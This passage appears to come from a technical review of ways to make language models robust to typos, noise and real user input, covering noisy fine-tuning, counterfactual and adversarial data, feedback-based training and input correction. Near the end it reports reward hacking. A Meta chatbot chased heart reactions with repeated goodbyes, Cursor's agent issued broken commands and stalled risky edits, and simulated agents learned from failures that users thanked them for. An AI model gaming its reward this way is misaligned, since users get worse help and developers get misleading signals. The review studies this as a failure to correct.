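| Llama-3.1 70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

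Tuning with all instructions altered ("noisy tuning") beat clean tuning in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, but the average advantage was only 0.8 points. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For Qwen-2.5 7B, noise in the test instructions lowered the MMLU score by 5.4 points after clean tuning, and noisy tuning recovered 0.3 of those points.

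The largest gain over clean tuning, 3.2 points for Qwen-2.5 7B on BIG-Bench Hard, only made up for most of the loss that clean tuning had caused by lowering the untuned model's score from 54.9 to 50.6. The gain disappeared when the model had to answer directly, without written reasoning. It then scored 14.5 before tuning, 43.2 after clean tuning and 42.1 after noisy tuning.

Llama-3.1 70B provides the strongest evidence for tuning on noisy text. Its MMLU score rose by 1.4 points on noisy instructions and by 0.5 points on the original ones.

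Part of the remaining loss may be impossible to recover because some noise removes information needed to answer the question. For example, one question asks which sentence has the correct adjective order. Replacing "correct" with "following" makes the question refer to an order that it never gives, and Llama-3.1 70B got that version wrong. It still answered correctly when the noise only misspelled words or removed function words.

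Alajrami and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 8B with all the words in every instruction shuffled. On ordinary tests, it did about as well as a model trained on intact instructions. They suggest that a model can often infer the task from the accompanying text. If so, the exact wording of instructions matters little in this kind of training, and corrupting it can't harm the model or teach it much.

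### The cost on clean requests

Noisy training can also lower a system's score on clean inputs. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) measured this for programming in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*. They started with 30,087 programming instructions and solutions and altered only the natural language, using nine methods that changed characters (such as typing errors), words (such as synonyms) or whole sentences (such as back-translation). They fine-tuned six models of up to 7 billion parameters, two of which differed only in numerical precision.

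The table shows the average share of 161 HumanEval problems that the models solved at the first attempt:

| Training | Clean requests | Noisy requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Fine-tuning on noisy data | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Training on noisy data raised the score on noisy requests by 20.6 points, but ordinary fine-tuning on clean data raised it by 20.1. The noise itself added only about half a point, which is less than one problem out of 161, and it lowered the score on clean requests by one point. If we compared the noise-trained model only with the untuned model, we would wrongly attribute almost all of the gain to the noise.

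Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how many requests are noisy. If noisy training gains g points on noisy requests and loses c points on clean ones, it pays only when the noisy share of requests is greater than

c / (c + g)

With c = 1.0 and g = 0.5, about two-thirds of requests would have to be as noisy as those in the test. That share seems unlikely for real typing errors.

Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. After noisy training, CodeLlama at full precision gained 3.9 points on noisy requests and lost 2.4 on clean ones, so by the same formula the training raises its overall score only if more than 38% of requests are noisy. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six models, did worse on both, falling from 51.5% to 50.0% on clean requests and from 45.2% to 42.4% on noisy ones.

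Liu and colleagues put more weight on relative degradation:

relative degradation = (clean score − noisy score) / clean score

Noisy training looks better when judged by degradation, the relative drop in score from clean to noisy problems, which averages 8.2% after noisy training and 12.8% after clean training. But degradation also shrinks when the clean score falls. StarCoderBase-1B, a small model, degraded by 3.5% on word-level noise after training on such noise, compared with 13.6% after clean training. A developer who chose by degradation would have picked the noise-trained version, even though it solved fewer of the clean problems (17.1% against 21.3%) and fewer of the noisy ones (16.5% against 18.4%).

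The study recommends altering 50% to 70% of the training data, the range that best balanced degradation against the score on clean data. The best proportion varied by model. The tests were mainly in Python, and preliminary tests in Java and C++ showed a notable loss of performance.

### Training on clean and noisy prompts together

Ordinary noisy training pairs an altered prompt with the right answer, but doesn't indicate that the altered prompt means the same as the original. In *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) add this information with a method called CoIPO, which they present as an alternative to correcting prompts before the model receives them.

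Each training step uses a clean prompt, a noisy version of it, and a clean prompt for an unrelated task. The model processes all three together with the right answer to the first prompt. At each word of that answer, the method compares the probabilities the model gives to possible words, and training lowers the quantity

L = KL(noisy ‖ clean) − KL(noisy ‖ unrelated)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Lowering L therefore makes the model treat the noisy prompt more like the clean one and less like the unrelated one.

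For example, suppose the possible answers are "yes" and "no". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after the clean prompt, 0.6 after the noisy one and 0.5 after the unrelated one. With natural logarithms, L is 0.31 − 0.02, or 0.29. If training raises the probability after the noisy prompt to 0.88 and leaves the others unchanged, L falls to about −0.32.

Yang and colleagues trained the models on 25 sets of tasks with definite answers and tested them on five classification datasets. The noise consisted of misspellings, word substitutions, random strings of letters and digits, and irrelevant additions such as "and 1+1=2". These are the average accuracies for Qwen2.5 models, with the noisy figures averaged over the four kinds of noise:

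| Parameters | Untuned: clean | Untuned: noisy | Ordinary noisy tuning: clean | Ordinary noisy tuning: noisy | CoIPO: clean | CoIPO: noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 75.3% | 71.5% | 77.9% | 76.6% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 14 billion | 80.0% | 76.8% | 80.2% | 79.7% | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| 72 billion | 84.2% | 79.5% | 84.2% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.9% |

CoIPO did best at every size. For the smallest model, it raised accuracy on noisy prompts by 11.9 points, but accuracy on clean prompts also rose by 8.6, so only about 3 points reflect greater resistance to noise. The rest probably came from practice at the tasks. The training data included question pairs from QQP, one of the five test datasets, so the model was trained on one of the tasks used to test it.

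The more complicated method's advantage over ordinary noisy tuning also shrinks with model size, from 6.8 points on noisy prompts at 7 billion parameters to 0.9 at 72 billion. A developer with a large model may gain little from it.

The researchers also checked whether the training harmed other abilities. On the programming benchmark MBPP, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 35.6% to 32.8%, while the 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 36.4% to 43.2%. All three Qwen models improved on GSM8K.

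### Testing on noise the model has not seen

The most common flaw in tests of this remedy is that the training and test prompts contain the same kinds of noise. CoIPO uses the same four kinds in both, and Alajrami and colleagues use the same six. A model can then learn patterns specific to the program that generates the noise, such as ignoring ten-character strings of random letters and digits. This helps it on the test but not with real users, who don't add random strings to their messages.

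Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another method that uses pairs of clean and noisy inputs, this time for summarising text, in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* They trained a model on news articles and tested it on biomedical papers with the same kinds of noise. This test shows whether resistance to those kinds of noise carries over to a new subject, but not how the model would handle other kinds.

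A better test leaves some kinds of noise out of training. Liu and colleagues report such a comparison for StarCoderBase-1B, with these shares of problems solved:

| Trained on | Clean | Character noise | Word noise | Sentence noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Character noise | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word noise | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
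| Sentence noise | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

Training the model on character noise raised its score on character noise by 1.3 points, but lowered its score on word noise by 3.2 points and on sentence noise by 2.3. A test on character noise alone would have missed these losses. Training on all three kinds avoided them, but the model had then seen every kind of noise in the table, so the results don't show how it would handle a new kind. With one small model and 161 problems, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

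Translation research found a much more severe failure with errors people had actually made. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained French-to-English systems on clean text, text with one keyboard error in every word, or text with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation.

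| Trained on | Clean text | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 34.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 31.9 | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Natural errors | 26.9 | 5.3 | 27.5 |

Training on keyboard errors raised the score on keyboard errors by more than 25 points and on natural errors by 0.6. Most of the natural French errors were wrong accents, confusions between words that sound alike, and wrong verb endings, which hitting a neighbouring key rarely produces. Training on both kinds of error worked for both in French, but the same mixture cut the German system's clean score from 27.5 to 6.6. The clean scores come from a test with scrambled letters, which makes no difference to this system because it ignores the order of letters within a word.

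Karpukhin and colleagues later showed that artificial errors can prepare a system for natural ones if the mixture is broad enough. During training they left 60% of words intact and applied one of four edits to the rest, turning "whale" into "whle", "wxhale", "whalz" or "wahle". They kept all natural errors for the test. These are the BLEU scores for German to English:

| Share of test words with natural errors | Trained on clean text | Trained with artificial errors |
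|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

At the highest error rate, training on artificial errors recovered about half of the loss. Deleted letters mattered most, and leaving them out of the mixture lowered the score from 23.3 to 15.0. Replacing letters, as keyboard errors do, did not help on its own. The researchers suggest that deletions and insertions make a system handle letters in unexpected positions, which would explain why training on keyboard errors did not generalize in Belinkov and Bisk's work.

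Training on noisy text also helps less when the input contains fewer errors. The German system gained 3.4 points at an error rate of 9.7%, close to that of Ravichander and colleagues' typists. At 2.4%, which may be closer to careful typists' error rate, it gained 0.2 points, less than the 0.7 it lost on clean text.

Karpukhin and colleagues then tried real Reddit posts, and the benefit disappeared. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. The posts differed from ordinary text in their new words, borrowed English, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". Random letter edits imitate none of these, and the posts did not contain especially many spelling mistakes. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) instead modelled its artificial noise on social media text, and recovered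 part of the quality that a translation system loses on naturally noisy text.

A developer can test this remedy by fine-tuning two copies of the same model, one on clean data and one on noisy data, with the same number of examples and equal effort spent tuning settings. The developer then tests both copies on clean inputs, the kinds of noise used in training, at least one kind left out of training, and a labelled sample of real users' messages. A gain only on the kinds of noise used in training means that the model has learned to handle those kinds. If the copy trained on noisy data also does better on noise it has not seen, it has learned something more general, but only the test on users' messages can show whether that matters in deployment.

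## Training on counterfactual, adversarial and real examples

Noise augmentation alters training examples without regard to what a system gets wrong. Once testing reveals a weakness, a developer can collect examples that target it. People can edit existing examples so that the right answer changes, write new ones that fool the current model, or label inputs from real users.

### Edits that change the right answer

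In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers for thousands of minimal edits that change an example's label. One worker made a negative film review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raising the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Counterfactually augmented data is used for training, whereas contrast sets use the same kind of edit for testing.

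After the edit, the words "sports movie" occur in one negative and one positive review, so only the edited words now help to predict the label. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews had treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. Adding the edited reviews to the training data removed both associations.

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on about 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited:

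| Test texts | Original reviews only | Half edited |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Film reviews, edited | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The last three rows are the most relevant to deployment, because nobody edited those texts. Accuracy on them rose by 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points, but it fell by 1.7 points on the original film reviews. Both training sets were small, though, and the comparison doesn't show whether edits would help a developer who already has many more ordinary reviews.

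The same researchers had collected edits for natural language inference. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on these edits helps a model generalize. They trained RoBERTa on either 1,700 original SNLI examples plus 6,600 edited ones, or 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, the model trained with edits did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples.

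One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged. On this test, the model trained with edits did worse than the model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues also found less variety in the edited data, which contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data.

### How an edit can suppress a useful clue

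Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false.

1. Some clues predict the answer everywhere, while others do so only in the training data. A model trained on ordinary data cannot tell them apart and uses both.
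2. An edit changes one useful clue and the label, and leaves everything else alone. Every unedited word therefore occurs with both labels.
3. The model learns to ignore the unedited words. That removes misleading clues, as intended, but it also removes useful clues that the worker happened not to edit.

In the example, the model learns to compare the verbs and may then miss an error in the number of children, such as "three" instead of "two".

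Joshi and He work this out for a linear model, which adds up weighted clues. For two useful clues and a misleading one, each averaging +1 for one label and −1 for the other with a variance of 1, their formulas give the weights below. The accuracies assume that the misleading clue is pure noise in deployment.

| Training data | First useful clue | Second useful clue | Misleading clue | Accuracy in deployment |
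|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Edits to both useful clues | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 92% |
| Edits to the first useful clue only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 84% |

Incomplete edits can thus leave a model worse off than no edits at all.

Experiments with RoBERTa gave similar results. Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by type and trained on 700 original examples plus 700 edits of a single type. Compared with training on 1,400 ordinary examples, training on inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 67.8% on replaced words and from 69.3% to 55.0% on changes to negation. Training on a broader type of edit, replacing whole phrases, did better than ordinary data on three of the five other types. Accuracy on MultiNLI also rose when the researchers mixed more types of edit into a training set of the same size.

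This argument helps explain why the earlier results differ. Edits beat ordinary inference data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples, probably because ordinary data becomes more varied as it grows, while workers keep making the same kinds of edit. The benefit also seems to depend on pretraining. On MultiNLI, training on edits changed BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

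Edits can strengthen a shortcut. The word "not" was already a clue to contradiction in SNLI, and adding the edits made it a stronger clue. On MultiNLI items that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training on ordinary examples. Neither kind of data removed the word-overlap shortcut that HANS detects.

A later study, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), had more favourable results. It used a language model to write looser counterfactuals, with larger changes and more varied wording. Training on these improved sentiment classification on both the original kind of text and other kinds, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. The linear model would predict this if larger edits change more of the useful clues. However, sentiment is the task where minimal edits had already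 helped, so the result does not show whether looser edits would help with inference.

### Examples written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write examples while a model answers them live, and try to find ones it gets wrong. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built Dynabench, a public web platform for this. Other people check the examples where the model and the writer disagreed, in case the writer was wrong. Developers can then train a stronger model on the collected examples and use it in the next round.

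The platform's inference task continues Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues had collected in three rounds. Workers saw a passage and a label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The first round used BERT. Later rounds used a group of RoBERTa models that had also trained on the examples from earlier rounds, and fewer than one attempt in ten produced a verified error. Models of the time that scored over 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds. Part of that difference arises because the test consists of items that similar models had failed.

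For the same reason, a better score on such items doesn't show that training on them helps with ordinary inputs. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in a randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They assigned workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool a related model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups used the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages.

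The researchers compared three sets of roughly 11,300 training questions each. The first contained all the training questions written against BERT that had fooled it, the second was a random selection of questions written against BERT, whether or not they had fooled it, and the third contained ordinary questions. The table gives RoBERTa's average F1 scores, calculated from the study's results on each dataset. The first column of scores covers three earlier adversarial test sets, and the second covers 12 question-answering datasets from other sources.

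| Training questions | Adversarial tests | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, random selection | 46.2 | 55.6 |
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| 23,100 existing questions | 37.5 | 59.1 |
| Existing plus ordinary | 42.2 | 61.4 |
| Existing plus adversarial, random selection | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Existing plus only those that fooled BERT | 50.0 | 55.8 |

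Training on adversarial questions helped RoBERTa answer other adversarial questions. On the 12 other datasets, adding the successful adversarial questions to the existing training data lowered the average score by more than three points, while adding ordinary questions raised it by more than two. DROP was an exception, where adversarial training beat ordinary training, but people had also written DROP's questions adversarially. On Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google, training on the random selection scored 62.6, about the same as training on ordinary questions (61.7), while training on the successful questions scored 56.6.

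The content of the questions suggests why. About 13% of the ordinary questions in the development set began with "when", compared with 4% of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who earned a bonus for each error asked about them less often. Some asked contrived questions about the numbers in the passage. Real users still ask when things happened, however well the model answers, so the training questions become less like theirs.

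The drift may be avoidable. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit. On Dynabench, workers who started from a sentence in a real review wrote more varied examples than those who started from nothing. Mixing in the original data may also help. Nie and colleagues found that training on both original and adversarial examples improved scores on the original test as well.

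Kiela and colleagues defend adversarial collection on different grounds, arguing that worst-case performance matters more than average performance if a system is to do critical work. This is a good reason to collect adversarial examples for testing, and perhaps for training systems whose users have a motive to fool them, such as hate-speech filters. It gives less reason to expect that training on them will improve answers to ordinary questions.

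### Telling a gap in the data from a limit of the model

Labelled messages from real users avoid the drift, but a new product has few of them. Labelling more is worthwhile only if the model can learn from them. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes a quick way to check this. It starts with a model that does well on its original test but badly on a challenge set, which here would be a labelled sample of users' messages. The developer trains the model further on a small part of the challenge set, then scores it on the rest and on the original test.

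| Challenge score | Original score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises close to the original score | Stays the same | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Stays low | Stays the same | The model cannot learn the task in this form |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in how often each label occurs |

In the first case, more labelled messages should help. In the second, a different model is the better choice, although a few hundred examples may have been too few. In the third, the labels are worth checking, because inconsistent labelling like that in HINT3 could make two datasets conflict even if their inputs were alike.

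*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the third outcome with RoBERTa models that judge whether a statement follows from a table. After further training on 100, 200 or 300 altered examples, the models scored higher on the altered tests but lower on the original ones.

A rising score on a challenge set can also be misleading. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) mentions the suspicion that inoculated models overfit to peculiarities of the challenge set. A developer who uses users' messages can guard against this by training on one month's messages and testing on those sent by different people the following month.

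### Learning from users' reactions

A popular chatbot receives far more messages than anyone could label, so recent methods treat the user's reaction as the label. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The method shows the objection to the same model and recalculates how probable each word of the old answer would have been:

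A = log(probability given the objection / original probability)

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. If the objection lowers the probability of a word from 0.6 to 0.1, A is log(1/6), or −1.8. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move, so A is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

The researchers trained on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with older OpenAI models. One set came from the roughly 3% of WildChat that other researchers had selected for containing feedback, and the other was a random sample. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B:

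| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and a change of about a point could be due to chance. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers in the selected conversations cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those answers came from weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

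All these scores come from benchmarks, so they don't show whether users would notice any improvement. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports clear gains from a fixed set of real conversations. It predicts larger gains for a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users, but does not test such a model.

Two companies have tested models trained on live feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. They trained one model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, then rewarded the chatbot for messages that this model scored highly. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts per version, hearts became 9.7% more frequent with a small weight on this reward and 28% more frequent with a larger one.

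Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase was a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages. Scores from a separate helpfulness model, trained on annotators' preferences, fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Because people often leave a heart when a conversation ends, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Raising a reward by exploiting its flaws is called reward hacking.

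*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' responses as often as every five hours, using billions of tokens (pieces of words) each time. In a live comparison, the retrained agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The company gives no margins of error for these figures.

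Reward hacking occurred here too. Training discarded invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues corrected both behaviors by changing the reward.

Even a signal from real use needs careful interpretation. Cursor reports that its retrained autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people typed as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

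### What happens when a model learns from polite users

Repeated retraining can make small errors in the feedback accumulate. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this with a very small model that shopped in an artificial online store and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The model initially scored about 13 out of 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 after a week and 27 after two.

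Kongsilp then had a separate model judge each attempt from the simulated user's reaction. In three of five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night because the model had trained on one to three failed attempts after which the user said something like "thank you so much for trying". With a stricter judge that ignored such thanks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, apparently because the judge accepted too few examples.

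On customer-service tasks, the simulated customer could not see whether the agent had changed the booking correctly. In 80% of the accepted attempts, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the shopping model mainly learned to complete a purchase, so the rate of collapse is weak evidence about large products. Cursor also tests each new version before releasing it, which should catch a collapse. But real customers often cannot see a mistake either, and when they can't, their reactions cannot reveal it.

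Learning from live use also puts privacy at risk. Users' messages can contain names, medical details or company code, and models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, as they did with leaked benchmark items. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance, and warn that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Training on the user's device would keep the messages there. Kongsilp's whole system ran on one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a night's training in the store took one to four minutes. However, a single user gives few clear verdicts, and a shortage of examples was a likely cause of the slow decline in the best runs.

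### Cost per example and gain on unedited data

Prices are available for the crowdsourced data, at US rates from 2019 to 2021.

| Source of examples | Approximate cost | Result on data nobody edited |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | $0.94 per edit kept | 3.6 to 5.1 points better than ordinary data on sentiment, no better on inference |
| Questions that fool a model | $0.70 per success | About 6.5 F1 points worse than ordinary questions |
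| Labelled user messages | $0.45 for three simple judgements | Not compared with the same amount of other data |
| Unlabelled user reactions | No labelling, but heavy computing | 9.7% to 28% more hearts at Meta, 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies at Cursor |

The first figure is the $10,778 that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton spent divided by the 11,504 edited examples they kept, so it includes the cost of checking and of rejected work. The second covers only writers' pay in the randomised study, which was 15 cents a question plus a 15-cent bonus for each success. About 27% of the questions written against BERT ended up in the set of successes. The third is an estimate based on the 15 cents that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid for each label check. Medical or legal labels would cost far more. Meta used 256 high-end processors for one to two days per round of training.

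In the randomised study, an ordinary question cost 15 cents, less than a quarter of the price of a successful adversarial one, and was better training for ordinary inputs. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers take about as long to edit an inference example as to write a new one, so an edit is worth buying only if it improves the model more than a new example would. It may do so when a developer has only a few hundred examples or wants to remove one known shortcut, provided the edits vary.

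Of the tests here, only the live ones measured an effect on real users, but hearts and dissatisfied replies cannot be converted into accuracy. For a developer with a modest budget, the most sensible first purchase is a few hundred labelled user messages, which can be used for the inoculation test. If the score on later messages rises and the original score does not fall, labelling more messages is likely to help.

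## Correcting inputs, declining and asking questions

Many companies rent a model from a supplier and cannot change its weights, the numbers set during training. They can still change the model's input and what happens to its answers. A program can correct a user's message before passing it to the model, and the system can decline a request or ask for missing details when its confidence is low.

### French text with missing accents and typing errors

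Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested spelling correction and a way of adjusting confidence. They took 4,200 French multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, covering tasks such as rating reviews, reading comprehension and mathematics. They removed apostrophes from a third of the questions ("jai" for "j'ai"), removed accents from another third ("ecole" for "école"), and replaced letters in the rest with their neighbours on the French keyboard.

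Each question had three versions: the original, one with light errors and one with heavier errors. The light version altered 2.5% of words for apostrophes and 5% for the other two kinds of error. The heavier version kept those edits and altered about twice as many words. The edits did little damage to the questions. After checks by two language models and three human annotators, the researchers replaced only four.

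They tested six models on 3,360 of the questions and kept the other 840 for adjusting confidence. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Original | Heavier errors | Heavier errors, spelling restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 61.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | 74.7% | 74.9% |
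| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 78.0% | 78.3% |

The heavier errors lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant only for the two smaller Qwen models. Typing errors lowered scores the most, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Any remedy could therefore recover only a little.

To correct the spelling, the researchers ran every question through LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker. They took its first suggestion for each error and accepted it only if it restored an apostrophe or accent, or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. These corrections recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the heavier errors, averaged over the six models. For several models, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

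### When correction does harm

Across the six models, restoring the heavier version turned 517 wrong answers into right ones and 413 right answers into wrong ones. On the original questions, it turned 24 wrong answers right and 28 right answers wrong, out of more than 20,000, so running the checker on clean text did almost no harm.

The test favoured restoration, because the three rules for accepting a suggestion match the three kinds of error that the researchers introduced. Real users also leave out or double letters, and these rules would not fix those errors. The researchers also excluded some words that become a different word without their accent, where a checker has to guess which one the user meant. For example, "dû" ("owed") becomes "du" ("of the").

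Correction can introduce errors in names and dialect, which the French benchmark did not examine. A checker that relies on a dictionary may change an unusual surname into a common word, so the system looks up the wrong customer. In African American English, "she be working" means she usually works, so a program that corrects it to "she is working" changes the meaning. A developer should at least protect names, product codes and numbers from correction, and check the effect of correction separately for speakers of each dialect the product serves.

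### Prompting a model to restore its own input

A language model can correct more kinds of error than a spelling checker. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) gave a model pairs of damaged and intact questions and had it write an instruction for restoring the damaged ones. The model then used this instruction to restore new questions, and answered them using a second generated instruction.

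The researchers tested this on six sets of arithmetic problems. With a plain prompt and undamaged questions, average accuracy was 84.3%. With damaged questions it was as follows:

| Damage | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Restoration and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or changed letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike symbols | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Words out of order | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
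| Words that sound alike | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant facts added | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.0% |

For the first four kinds of damage, restoration was only 0.3 to 2.7 points better than asking the model to reason step by step. Some of its advantage over the plain prompt may therefore come from better instructions for solving the problem. On one of the six sets, with words out of order, restoration scored lower than the plain prompt (84.6% against 88.6%). The instruction for restoring questions also came from examples with the same kinds of damage as the test.

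The large gain came on problems with irrelevant facts, where the model has to remove or ignore whole statements. Doing so is fairly safe in an arithmetic puzzle, but in a complaint or a description of symptoms, a detail that looks irrelevant may be the important one.

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, warn that a model rewriting a programming request may delete constraints or invent new requirements. Their method retrains the model, but it includes a check that any system could use. If the rewritten request's length differs from the original's by more than half, the system uses the original. The check takes little computation, but it would miss a deleted "not" or a changed number. Self-correction also makes users wait longer, since the model must process each message at least twice.

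### Temperature scaling

Correction leaves some errors in place, so it helps to know which answers are doubtful. Yu and colleagues measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. Gemma-3-27B was already overconfident on the original questions, with an average difference of 16.4 points, and the heavier writing errors raised this only to 16.6.

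Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing the model's scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(s_y / T) / Σ exp(s_k / T)

Here s_y is the score of answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. For Gemma-3-27B the best T was 2.38, which turns a 95% probability on a question with two options into about 78%. The answer with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

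The researchers fitted T on the original versions of the 840 questions they had kept back. They minimised the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Fitting T on the misspelled versions gave nearly the same values, so a company could probably use clean text. With the heavier misspellings, scaling cut Gemma-3-27B's calibration error from 16.6 to 3.1 points and Qwen3-8B's from 5.6 to 2.4.

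The two remedies combine well because they act on different things. Restoration can change which answer the model gives, and scaling changes only its confidence in that answer. These are the penalties with the heavier errors, where lower is better:

| Model | Neither | Restoration | Scaling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.897 | 0.879 | 0.605 | 0.592 |
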